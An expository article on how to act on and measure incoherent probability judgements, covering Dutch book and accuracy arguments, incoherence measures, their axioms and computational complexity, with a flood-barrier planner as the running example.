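# How to act on probability judgements that contradict one another

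## Why conflicting probabilities leave a decision undetermined

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its standard advice is to assign a probability to each possible outcome and take the option with the best average result, weighted by probability. This requires the agent (the person, institution or program that has to choose) to have one set of probabilities. Many agents instead hold judgements that no single set of probabilities can satisfy, so the average depends on which judgement they start from. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, observed that the standard theory offers such an agent little help, since the problem is not formally recognised in it.

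A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain has credence 0.7 in rain. A *possible world* specifies whether each proposition under discussion is true, so if rain is the only topic, there are two worlds, one wet and one dry. To find the *expected utility* of an option, the agent multiplies the value of its outcome in each world by the credence in that world and adds up the results. If the outcomes are costs, the same sum gives an expected cost, and the best option is the one with the lowest expected cost.

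### The barrier example

A planner has to decide before the wet season whether to put up a flood barrier. The barrier costs 3.9 and stops all the damage. Without it, a flood costs 10.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Do not build | 10 | 0 |

If the probability of a flood is p, not building costs 10p on average, so building is cheaper on average whenever p is above 0.39. The planner gives the probability of a flood as 0.3, but on another day gives the probability of a season without a flood as 0.5.

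If we take the planner's probability of 0.3 for a flood, not building has an expected cost of 3, which is less than the 3.9 cost of building, so the planner should not build. If we instead take the planner's probability of 0.5 for no flood, the probability of a flood is also 0.5. Not building then has an expected cost of 5, so the planner should build. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the results differ because the planner's two probabilities add up to 0.8, and the planner hasn't said how to assign the missing 0.2.

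The choice of probability changes the planner's decision only if the barrier costs between 3 and 5. At 2, both calculations favour building it, and at 6, both oppose it.

### Which credences fit together

For a finite list of propositions, the laws of probability consist of three axioms. No probability is negative. A proposition that must be true has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. "Flood" and "no flood" cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so by the second and third axioms their probabilities must add up to 1.

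An agent seldom has a credence in every proposition that the axioms cover; the planner has only two. The useful definition is therefore the one in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007): credences are *coherent* if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them, and *incoherent* otherwise.

Each world can be written as a row of truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false, in the order of the list. For the planner, the flood world is (1, 0) and the dry world is (0, 1). A probability distribution puts a weight on each world, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Averaging the rows with those weights gives the same probabilities. So every coherent set of credences is a mixture, or weighted average, of the rows, and every such mixture is coherent because its weights can serve as the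 distribution. This characterisation goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. These mixtures make up the *coherent set*. For the planner, they are the pairs (p, 1 − p), which form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0.3, 0.5) is not on that line.

Longer lists work the same way, and logical relations between the propositions rule out some worlds. For "a severe flood" and "a flood", only the worlds (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are possible, because every severe flood is a flood. Their mixtures fill a triangle in which the credence in a severe flood never exceeds the credence in a flood. A forecaster's credences of 0.95 in a severe flood and 0.55 in a flood would fall outside this triangle.

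### The Dutch book

Suppose the planner treats credences as prices. At 0.3 the planner will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the river floods, and at 0.5 a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor buys one of each and hands over 0.8. Exactly one of the tickets must pay, so the bettor collects 1. The planner is down 0.2 in either world, and the bettor needed to know nothing about the river. (If the two credences had added up to more than 1, the bettor would have sold the tickets instead of buying them.)

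A collection of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*. Each bet is fair by the agent's own credences, but together they lose the agent money whatever happens. The guaranteed 0.2 is the *sure loss*, and its size depends on the stakes. Every incoherent set of credences is open to a Dutch book, a result known as the Dutch book theorem. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955, which is that no coherent set is open to one. Hájek insists in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the case for coherence needs both theorems, because obeying the axioms would protect nobody if everybody were open to sure losses.

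One piece of geometry, again de Finetti's, gives both results, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets it out. Treat the credences as a point c and each world as a point w. An agent who buys tickets in amounts S at prices c gains S · (w − c) in world w, where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add". If c is incoherent, let c\* be the nearest point in the coherent set, and let S = c − c\*. Because the coherent set contains the straight line between any two of its points, no world can lie beyond c\* in the direction of c, which means that S · (w − c\*) is never above zero. Then

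S · (w − c) = S · (w − c\*) − |c − c\*|² ≤ −|c − c\*|²,

and the agent loses in every world. For the planner the nearest coherent point is (0.4, 0.6), so S is (−0.1, −0.1), the minus signs meaning that the planner sells. The loss is 0.02 either way. Multiply the stakes by ten and the 0.2 comes back.

Conversely, if c is coherent, it is a mixture of the worlds. The agent's gains across the worlds, weighted by that mixture, average to zero whatever the bets were, so they cannot be negative in every world.

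Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but it may not prove what it is supposed to, because the planner can refuse to bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, notes the complaint that there are no clever bookmakers who know people's credences and can force them to bet. Hájek compares the bare possibility of meeting one to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is little reason to avoid Venice. A kind stranger could also use the same prices to sell the planner both tickets for 0.8, so that the planner gains 0.2. An agent with good reason to expect kind strangers might even profit from incoherence.

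The usual reply, which its defenders trace to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", is that the planner values the same thing inconsistently, and losing money to the bettor only exposes this. The two tickets together pay 1 whatever happens, yet the planner values that guaranteed payment at 1 when it is offered whole and at 0.8 when it is split between two tickets. Brad Armendt, who defends this reading, calls it "divided-mind inconsistency".

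This reply is more convincing for the barrier than for the tickets. A planner can turn down a bet, but putting off the decision until the rains come is the same as not building. Here too, the planner's own answers imply two different values, 3 and 5, for the same act of not building.

Adding up the prices of separate bets assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts, which can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. This is probably a minor worry for a planner with a large budget and small stakes.

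The first step has a more awkward gap, which the entry credits Brian Hedden with pointing out. It doesn't establish that a credence of 0.3 makes 0.3 the fair price of a ticket. The standard calculation gives weight 0.3 to the flood and 0.7 to its absence, but the planner's credence in "no flood" is 0.5. With the planner's own credences, selling the flood ticket at 0.3 is worth 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.06, and selling the other ticket at 0.5 is worth −0.10. A planner who calculates this way refuses both sales and avoids the Dutch book. The argument's prices therefore presuppose much of what it was meant to establish.

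However, this way of calculating still leaves the agent with two valuations of the same thing. The barrier costs 3.9 in any weather, but the calculation gives it an expected cost of 0.3 × 3.9 + 0.5 × 3.9 = 3.12.

### Accuracy without bets

Another argument against incoherence is based on accuracy rather than money. It starts by measuring how far credences are from the truth. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its proposition. A lower score means greater accuracy.

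| Credences in (flood, no flood) | Score if it floods | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Moving from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6) brings the planner closer to the truth in both worlds, and the planner can know this without knowing anything about the weather. One set of credences has *accuracy dominance* over another when it is more accurate in every possible world. The improvement in each world is 0.02, which is the squared distance between the two points and also the amount the planner lost in the small version of the Dutch book. Both arguments rest on the fact that the nearest coherent point is closer to every world than the original incoherent point is.

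Predd and colleagues proved that every incoherent set of credences is less accurate, in every world, than some coherent set, and that no coherent set has an alternative that is at least as accurate in every world. The theorem holds for any continuous scoring rule that is *proper*, meaning that agents expect their best score from reporting their true credences. An agent with a credence of 0.6, for instance, expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65.

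The planner's case against (0.3, 0.5) depends on the scoring rule being proper. If the score is the plain difference instead of its square, the same agent expects a worse score from honesty (0.48) than from the exaggeration (0.47), and the planner's case fails. Both (0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6) then score 1.2 in a flood and 0.8 without one, and no other pair of credences does better in both worlds. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) is about finding the weakest condition on a strictly proper rule under which dominance still holds.

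Even where the theorem applies, it gives the planner a reason to change credences without determining which new ones to adopt. On the Brier score, the coherent pairs that dominate (0.3, 0.5) put the probability of a flood between about 0.392 and 0.412, which is always above 0.39, so the planner would build. But the logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence if the proposition is true, and minus the logarithm of one minus the credence if it is false. On that score the range runs from about 0.387 to 0.408, and a planner who moved to 0.388 would not build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses the general worry, raised by the philosopher Aaron Bronfman, that if different respectable measures recommend different replacements, perhaps the agent is allowed to keep the original credences.

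Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different objection, based on evidence. Suppose that the planner's 0.3 for a flood rests on a long record of river levels, while the 0.5 for no flood is a guess. The planner will want to keep the 0.3. But no pair that keeps it dominates (0.3, 0.5) on the Brier score, because raising the second number worsens the score if the river floods and lowering it worsens the score if the river doesn't. The coherent pair that keeps the 0.3 is (0.3, 0.7), which scores much worse than (0.3, 0.5) in a flood. The planner therefore needs further arguments to decide which coherent replacement to adopt, if any.

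### Too many judgements or too few

Incoherent credences are easy to confuse with incomplete ones because both can leave an agent unable to decide. Nau distinguishes them by counting the probability distributions that agree with everything the agent has asserted. Ideally there is exactly one, but he says that in practice there are likely to be many or none. The credences are incomplete if there are many, and incoherent if there are none, because the agent has then asserted more than any distribution can satisfy.

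The planner's numbers can illustrate either condition. If 0.3 for a flood and 0.5 for no flood are exact values, no probability of a flood is consistent with both. If they are minimums, any probability of a flood from 0.3 to 0.5 is consistent with both. The planner's judgements then don't contradict each other, but the barrier decision is still open because the threshold of 0.39 falls inside that range.

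The bettor also can't profit this way from a planner whose numbers are minimums. That planner will pay up to 0.3 for a flood ticket but won't sell one for less than 0.5, and won't sell a no-flood ticket for less than 0.7. Buying both would now cost the bettor 1.2 for a payout of 1. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), following the statistician Peter Walley, states more generally that an agent with separate bounds on buying and selling prices is safe from sure loss as long as the bounds meet some mild conditions. Minimums of 0.6 for a flood and 0.7 for no flood would still conflict, as exact values can, because they add up to more than 1.

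The difference affects what the planner should do next. A range of 0.3 to 0.5 may narrow with more evidence or thought, and until then every number in it remains a candidate. If the planner instead treats (0.3, 0.5) as exact values, no number is a candidate until the planner gives something up.

### Where the conflict comes from

Probability judgements often conflict only because the questions were asked separately. The planner answered on two different days and never compared the numbers. Researchers now test language models in the same way, by asking related questions separately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 1, and whether the model gives an event the same probability under two descriptions.

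Prob, ability judgements from different sources can conflict even when each source is coherent. For example, a hydrologist puts the probability of a flood at 0.3, an insurer puts the probability of a dry season at 0.5, and the planning office copies both figures into one file, where they add up to 0.8 instead of 1. A single program can also produce conflicting probabilities when it approximates them. If it estimates the chance of a flood from one batch of simulated seasons and the chance of a dry season from another, the two estimates will rarely add up to exactly 1, however good the simulation is.

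The last cause is the hardest to remove because the axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, including those nobody has noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books gives the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they have not heard that it has been proved. Strictly speaking, that person is incoherent, but they may be responding sensibly to their evidence. A planner can check whether two numbers add up to 1, but nobody can check a large body of opinion against all of its logical consequences. According to the entry, trying to do so would be hopeless for most people and would do more harm than good.

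## Testing judgements for conflict and measuring its size

Many conflicts are harder to spot than 0.3 and 0.5 failing to add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives "warm" 0.8, "rainy" 0.7, and "warm and rainy" 0.4. No two of these credences conflict, but together they put the probability of "warm or rainy" at 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) points out that this sum must not exceed 1 even if nobody asked about "warm or rainy". A checklist of rules would therefore have to cover propositions the forecaster never judged, so it is easier to start from the possible worlds.

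### Writing out the worlds and looking for a Dutch book

For example, a forecaster watches two rivers and has four credences. Each column of the table is a possible world, with a 1 for each proposition that is true in that world and a 0 for each that is false.

| | Both flood | Only the east | Only the west | Neither | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The east river floods | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
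| The west river floods | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both flood | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| At least one floods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

A bettor now looks for a Dutch book. Write c_i for the credence in proposition i, and b_i for the *stake*, which is the number of tickets on that proposition that the bettor buys at the price c_i. A negative stake means that the bettor sells. Each ticket pays 1 if its proposition is true. If M_ij is the 0 or 1 in row i and column j, the bettor's profit in world j is

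b_1(M_1j − c_1) + b_2(M_2j − c_2) + … + b_n(M_nj − c_n).

The bettor wants the worst of these profits, across all the columns, to be as large as possible. Doubling every stake would double any sure profit, so the search needs a limit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, let the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. The bettor's problem is then:

maximise t, where the profit in every world is at least t, and |b_1| + … + |b_n| ≤ 1.

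This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves it quickly when the table is not too large.

For the two rivers, the best plan is to buy a quarter of a ticket on each of the first two propositions and sell a quarter on each of the last two. The purchases cost 0.225 and the sales bring in 0.25. The payouts cancel in every column, so the bettor keeps 0.025. *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) uses the same four prices for tickets on two stock indices, where trading whole tickets earns a sure $0.10. The forecaster broke the rule that the probabilities of two events add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one, since the sums here are 0.9 and 1.0.

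If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, the credences are coherent. If it is above zero, they are incoherent, and the propositions with non-zero stakes form a group that conflicts. A profit of zero does not show that the credences are accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The test also covers only credences held at one time, and a plan for changing them later can introduce other conflicts.

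### Why the profit is also a distance

For the planner with 0.3 for a flood and 0.5 for no flood, there are two worlds and two stakes. The bettor's profit is 0.7b_1 − 0.5b_2 if the river floods and −0.3b_1 + 0.5b_2 if it doesn't. Half a ticket on each gives 0.1 in both worlds. To see that no other stakes do better, average the two profits with weights 0.4 and 0.6:

0.4(0.7b_1 − 0.5b_2) + 0.6(−0.3b_1 + 0.5b_2) = 0.1b_1 + 0.1b_2.

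The stakes add up to at most 1, so this average is at most 0.1. The worse of the two profits can't be higher than their average, so it is also at most 0.1. The weights in the average are the probabilities (0.4, 0.6), the nearest coherent pair to the planner's (0.3, 0.5). Each of the planner's credences is 0.1 below the corresponding probability in that pair.

The same thing happens with any list of propositions. Choose any probability distribution over the worlds, and let p_i be the probability it gives to proposition i. The bettor's guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit under that distribution, so

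guaranteed profit ≤ b_1(p_1 − c_1) + … + b_n(p_n − c_n) ≤ the largest of the deviations |p_i − c_i|.

The last step holds because the stakes add up to at most 1, and the bettor can do no better than put the whole amount on the proposition with the largest deviation. The inequality holds for every coherent p, so the tightest ceiling on the sure profit comes from the coherent p whose largest deviation is smallest. The *duality* theorem for linear programs guarantees that the bettor can reach that ceiling. Every linear program that maximises one quantity has a dual program that minimises another, and under mild conditions the two have the same optimal value. Here the bettor maximises a sure profit, and the dual program minimises the distance from the credences to the coherent set.

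If we limit each stake to 1 separately instead of limiting their total, only the last step changes. The bettor can now put a full stake on every proposition, so the upper limit on the gain is the sum of the deviations instead of the largest one. The planner's bettor buys one whole ticket of each kind and earns 0.2, which equals the summed deviation, 0.1 + 0.1. Every coherent pair with a flood probability from 0.3 to 0.5 has a summed deviation of 0.2, so this measure doesn't single out (0.4, 0.6). De Bona and Finger (2014) proved both equalities in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, and they credit Nau with mentioning similar results earlier. Before 2014, the computer scientists who minimised distances and the philosophers who maximised sure losses had apparently not noticed that they were often computing the same number.

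If the squares of the stakes must add up to at most 1, the same argument gives the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the squared distance from the first section.

| Limit on the bettor | Matching distance | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes add up to at most 1 | Largest single deviation | 0.1 |
| No stake is above 1 | Sum of the deviations | 0.2 |
| The squares of the stakes add up to at most 1 | Straight-line distance | 0.141 (squared, 0.02) |

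The planner can use these scores to rule out rounding as the explanation. Andrews and Sarkar ask for probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding shifts each one by at most 0.00005 and can't produce a stake-capped score above that. The planner answers to one decimal place, so rounding could account for a score of up to 0.05, but not for the planner's score of 0.1.

### Ranges, conditions and confidence

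De Bona and Finger extend the program to judgements that are ranges. Each judgement has a lower and an upper bound, and only the amount by which a bound has to be relaxed counts as a deviation. The conflicting minimums from the first section, 0.6 for a flood and 0.7 for no flood, add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. Lowering each minimum by 0.15 removes the conflict, so the summed deviation is 0.3 and the largest deviation is 0.15.

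Judgements can also be conditional. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (Thimm, 2009) gives an example, adapted here to floods. Someone judges that the probability of a flood is 0.6 if there is a storm and 0.8 if there isn't, that the probability of a storm is 0.5, and that the probability of a flood is 0.2. The first three judgements imply a flood probability of 0.7, which is 0.5 higher than the fourth judgement.

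Conditional judgements make the arithmetic harder. The first judgement requires that the probability of "flood and storm" equal 0.6 times the probability of "storm". If the 0.6 can change too, the program has to multiply two unknowns and is no longer linear. De Bona and Finger use Nico Potyka's solution, which applies the correction to the whole equation instead of to the 0.6. A deviation then counts for less when its condition is improbable. The resulting score equals the sure loss from bets that are called off if the condition fails, so it can still be read as an amount of money.

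If the planner trusts some judgements more than others, the program can give each proposition its own limit on stakes. Suppose the 0.3 is again based on river records and the 0.5 is a guess. The planner might then allow stakes of up to 5 on the first and 1 on the second. Changing the 0.3 now adds five times as much to the distance as changing the 0.5 by the same amount. The planner's score is still 0.2, but (0.3, 0.7) is now the only coherent pair at that distance.

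### Dividing the sure loss by the size of the bets

In the first section, the planner lost 0.02 to one Dutch book and 0.2 to another, although the planner's credences were the same in both. The amount of a sure loss therefore depends on the size of the bettor's stakes as well as on the planner's incoherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, proposed dividing the loss by the amount that one of the two parties has invested in the bets. The result is a rate, like a percentage return, and doesn't change if the bettor doubles every stake.

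Each party to a bet might have to set aside enough money to cover the worst outcome, and this deposit is an *escrow*. When the planner sells a flood ticket at 0.3, the planner could lose 0.7 and the bettor could lose 0.3. In Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, the three statisticians compare dividing by the incoherent party's escrow, dividing by the other party's escrow, and dividing by the stake, which they call the neutral choice. When there are several bets, they either add up the individual amounts or take the largest. That makes six measures. For the planner's Dutch book, with one ticket of each kind and a sure loss of 0.2, the six are:

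| The loss divided by | Amounts added up | Largest amount only |
|---|---|---|
| The stake | 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 |
| The most the planner can lose | 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.167 | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286 |
| The most the bettor can lose | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The neutral row contains the two measures from the linear programs. The 0.25 also follows from a formula in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999). If exactly one of several events must happen, and their prices add up to a total s below 1, the bettor's best rate of profit is (1 − s)/s. For the planner, s is 0.8, so the rate is 0.25.

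De Bona and Finger found that the escrow measures are also distances, but relative ones. The 0.25 means the planner could make the two credences coherent by raising each by 25 per cent, to 0.375 and 0.625.

When prices add up to more than 1, the best Dutch book may leave some of them out. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen. One agent gives them credences of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so both agents' credences add up to 1.5. The bettor does best against the first agent by selling tickets on all three events, for a rate of 1/3. Against the second, the bettor does better by selling only the tickets priced at 0.6 and 0.7, for a rate of 3/7. The third ticket's price is so low that selling it too would mean setting aside a lot of money for a small gain.

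The choice of divisor matters most when a credence is extreme. An agent with a credence of 0.01 in something impossible will pay 0.01 for a worthless ticket and lose the whole escrow, so dividing by the agent's escrow gives a rate of loss of 1. The rate is also 1 for a credence of 0.9 in the same impossible thing, and it drops to 0 only when the credence is exactly 0. Dividing by the stake gives 0.01 and 0.9, which is surely closer to what most people would mean by a degree of incoherence. Dividing by the bettor's escrow can be even worse. If an agent is certain of a flood and also certain of no flood, the bettor can sell the agent both tickets at 1 each without risking anything, so the rate has no upper limit.

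The escrows have the advantage of a practical interpretation in terms of covering bets. Schervish and colleagues have found no such interpretation for the neutral choice, but they think the neutral measures may have better mathematical properties. The neutral measures seem better for comparing the credences of people who don't intend to bet, while the escrow rates may be more useful in a real market, where traders have to post deposits.

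The method also works on agents who never state a probability. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician who tests whether an unknown mean is 0 or 1, and who always uses the most powerful test with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting 0 when it is true. If either kind of mistake carries a loss of 1, this test is the best choice for only one prior probability that the mean is 0. That probability is about 0.76 if the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.67 if it has a standard deviation of 2. But the instrument's precision is not evidence about the mean. The statistician in effect posts two prices for one ticket, and can be guaranteed to lose up to 8.3 per cent of the escrow.

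### The worst conflict or all of them

Which of two agents is more incoherent can depend on whether we measure the largest deviation or the summed deviation. Suppose two planners each give a probability of flood and of no flood for the same four rivers.

| | Largest deviation | Summed deviation | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A: (0.3, 0.5) for one river, (0.4, 0.6) for the other three | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
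| Planner B: (0.35, 0.55) for all four rivers | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Planner A is twice as incoherent as planner B when measured by the largest deviation, half as incoherent when measured by the summed deviation, and equally incoherent when measured by squared distance. With five rivers instead of four and the same pattern of credences, planner B would be more incoherent by squared distance as well.

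The philosopher Julia Staffel thinks the summed deviation is the right measure of *overall* incoherence. Few people can make all their credences coherent, and Staffel wants a measure that shows when someone has come closer to doing so. The largest deviation is poorly suited to this. Suppose planner A also had (0.35, 0.55) for the three other rivers and then corrected all three. The summed deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but the largest deviation would stay at 0.1, because a bettor with a fixed total stake puts all of it where the return is highest and so only the worst conflict affects the result.

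*Settling the Unsettled*, a review of a later book by Staffel, describes a similar argument against merely qualitative measures, which might record which groups of credences are coherent but not how far the others are from coherence. The book considers four distances: the summed deviation, the straight-line distance, the largest deviation, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. Some optimisers minimise a relative of this last measure.

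Staffel's original betting measure had a technical fault in allowing only stakes of −1, 0 or 1. De Bona and Finger give a counterexample with four credences, which we can again apply to two rivers: 0.3 that the east river floods, 0.3 that the west river floods, 0.3 that both do, and 0.2 that exactly one does. The first two should add up to twice the third plus the fourth, but the first sum is 0.6 and the second is 0.8. To guarantee a profit from this, the bettor needs a stake on "both flood" twice as large as each of the other stakes. Stakes of −1, 0 or 1 don't allow that, so the agent avoids a sure loss despite being incoherent. If stakes can be any number from −1 to 1, the bettor can use a full stake on "both flood" and a half stake on each of the others, and earn 0.1 whichever rivers flood.

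Staffel's case for the summed deviation is convincing if the aim is to track an agent's progress across everything on the list. The largest deviation is better for finding how far any single credence might have to move. Neither measure depends on the decisions the agent faces, so a lower score doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. At the barrier's threshold of 0.39, all four of planner B's small conflicts leave the decision open, because the implied flood probabilities of 0.35 and 0.45 fall on either side of it. If the threshold were 0.32, none of planner B's conflicts would leave the decision open, but planner A's single larger conflict still would.

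### What a measure should satisfy

Another way to choose a measure is to list general requirements and check which measures meet them. Thimm adapted a set of these requirements from earlier work on inconsistency in classical logic, where statements are either true or false. In the table, a *free* judgement is one that belongs to no minimal conflicting group. A minimal conflicting group is incoherent, but removing any one of its members would make it coherent.

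| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The score is zero if the judgements are coherent, and above zero otherwise |
| Monotonicity | Adding a judgement never lowers the score |
| Super-additivity | Two lists with no judgement in common score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores |
| Weak independence | Adding a judgement about an unrelated subject leaves the score unchanged |
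| Independence | Adding a free judgement leaves the score unchanged |
| Penalty | Adding a judgement that is not free raises the score |
| Continuity | A small change in a credence makes only a small change in the score |

Thimm stated that the summed deviation meets all of them. De Bona and Finger proved that it can't, because no measure can satisfy consistency, independence and continuity at once.

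The proof assigns a credence of 0.5 + ε to "a flood with a storm", where ε is a small positive number, 0.5 to "a flood without a storm", and 0.8 to "a flood". The first two events can't both happen, and their credences add up to more than 1, so those credences conflict. The third credence doesn't conflict with either of them alone. It is therefore free, and under independence, removing it must not change the score.

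As ε shrinks to zero, the first two credences approach 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent together, so by consistency and continuity the score of that pair must approach zero. By independence, the score of all three must approach zero too. But when ε reaches zero, the first two credences imply that a flood is certain, while the third gives it only 0.8. The three are still incoherent, so by consistency their score must be positive. The score would therefore have to jump at ε = 0, which would violate continuity.

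With ε at 0.1, the first two credences are 0.6 and 0.5, and their summed deviation is 0.1. Adding the supposedly free 0.8 raises it to 0.3. The new credence was harmless only in the sense that deleting either of the others would leave a coherent list. If the agent keeps all three judgements and adjusts the numbers, the 0.8 requires larger adjustments, because small changes to the first two still leave them implying a probability of a flood close to 1.

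The penalty requirement fails for the summed deviation too. Suppose the planner adds to (0.3, 0.5) a credence of 0.5 in "the river tops its banks", and that this is another description of a flood. The new credence contradicts the 0.3, so it isn't free, and the score ought to rise. But the score stays at 0.2, because moving the 0.3 to 0.5 settles both disagreements.

At least one requirement has to be given up, and De Bona and Finger regard consistency as beyond dispute. Someone who gives up continuity could, for example, count the minimal conflicting groups. The planner's (0.3, 0.5) would then score 1, but so would (0.3, 0.6999), which is barely incoherent. This seems a poor way to treat numbers that people usually state only roughly.

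De Bona and Finger prefer to weaken independence. They observe that deleting a judgement is the same as widening it to a range from 0 to 1, which is usually more than coherence requires. With ε at 0.1, widening the three credences to 0.55–0.6, 0.45–0.5 and 0.8–1 is enough. A judgement is *innocuous* if it remains compatible with the others however the agent widens them to reach coherence. The 0.8 is not innocuous, but a judgement that the probability of a storm is between 0.3 and 0.8 would be. They replace independence with the requirement that removing an innocuous judgement leave the score unchanged. All the distances in the first table of scores satisfy this requirement, as well as consistency, continuity and monotonicity.

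The choice between the largest deviation and the summed deviation therefore depends on which requirement matters more to the agent. Within the family of distances that De Bona and Finger study, only the summed deviation satisfies super-additivity, which an agent needs if separate conflicts are to add up, and only the largest deviation always stays between 0 and 1, which gives a fixed scale.

### Why the full test can take too long

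The planner's table has two columns and the two-river table has four. In general, n logically independent propositions produce 2^n worlds, so thirty produce more than a billion. Checking whether a list of credences is coherent is known as *probabilistic satisfiability*, and De Bona and Finger note that it is NP-complete. That means that if a list is coherent, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check quickly. But the problem is at least as hard as thousands of other difficult ones, and nobody knows a method that solves all cases of any of them quickly.

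If m credences are coherent, there is a short proof of it, because some probability distribution that puts weight on at most m + 1 worlds matches them all. To prove that a hundred credences are coherent, someone can write down at most 101 worlds and their weights, and anyone can check the sums.

Testing credences for coherence is hard because a fast test would also solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, as a special case. Suppose an agent gives credence 1 to each of a long list of conditions, such as "the dam is open or the pump is on" and "the pump is off or the road is closed". These credences are coherent exactly when some world makes all the conditions true together, and deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem.

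Showing that credences are *in*coherent is hard for a different reason. A Dutch book is easy to write down, but someone then has to confirm that it pays in every world. Doty, whose proofs have a computer-checked version, shows that this amounts to MaxSAT, the problem of finding how many statements on a list can be true at once. Doty concludes that nobody should expect to check coherence reliably by hand.

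NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and many real lists are much easier. A program can start with a handful of worlds rather than the whole table, find the best bets against those, and then search for another world in which those bets do badly. It adds that world to the table and repeats the process until it can find no such world, at which point it has the answer. This method is called column generation, and De Bona and Finger cite work that uses methods of this kind to handle thousands of probabilities.

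### Checking a few propositions at a time

Testing only small groups of propositions takes less computation. For pairs, the program can check that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, or that "a severe flood" doesn't have a higher credence than "a flood". For groups of three, it can check that the credences in "a flood with a storm" and "a flood without a storm" add up to the credence in "a flood". *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows what such checks measure. If the bettor can trade in only one permitted group of at most k propositions at a time, the best guaranteed profit is the largest distance from coherence found in any one of those groups, where distance is again the largest single deviation.

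For a fixed k, the work grows at a manageable rate as the list gets longer. A list of 100 propositions contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four, and each group needs only a small linear program. The score can't go down as k increases, and it never exceeds the score from the full test. A conflict found by a local check therefore proves that the whole list is incoherent, but the list may still be incoherent if the check finds none.

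Checking credences in small groups can miss a conflict. In the two-river table, the credences were 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and any three of them are coherent. Without the 0.7, for instance, "at least one floods" could have a probability of 0.6, which fits the other three. A program that checks every pair and every group of three would therefore find no conflict, even though the bettor can make a sure profit from all four. In larger examples, checks on larger groups can also miss a conflict.

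Checking judgements only in pairs misses even simple errors. In one set of answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a stock's return that couldn't both occur, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Any two of these probabilities are coherent, but the three together are not, because the first two add up to 0.7833 rather than 0.8167. Dividing the gap of 0.0334 among three stakes gives a score of about 0.011.

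Local checks are a sensible first step for long lists, especially when the analyst knows which propositions are logically connected. A planning office that only combines two forecasts at a time may never need more. But if the checks find no conflict, the office should report "no conflict in any group of three", for example, rather than "coherent".

### Scores from different lists of questions

Andrews and Sarkar warn that their stake-capped score depends on which events the person is asked about, and that adding events can never lower it. The bettor can always stake zero on a new event, so every old Dutch book remains available. If a planner is asked only for the probability of a flood, the answer of 0.3 is coherent and the score is 0. If the planner is then asked for the probability of no flood, the second answer raises the score to 0.1. The planner was just as confused before the second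 question, but the first answer alone could not show it.

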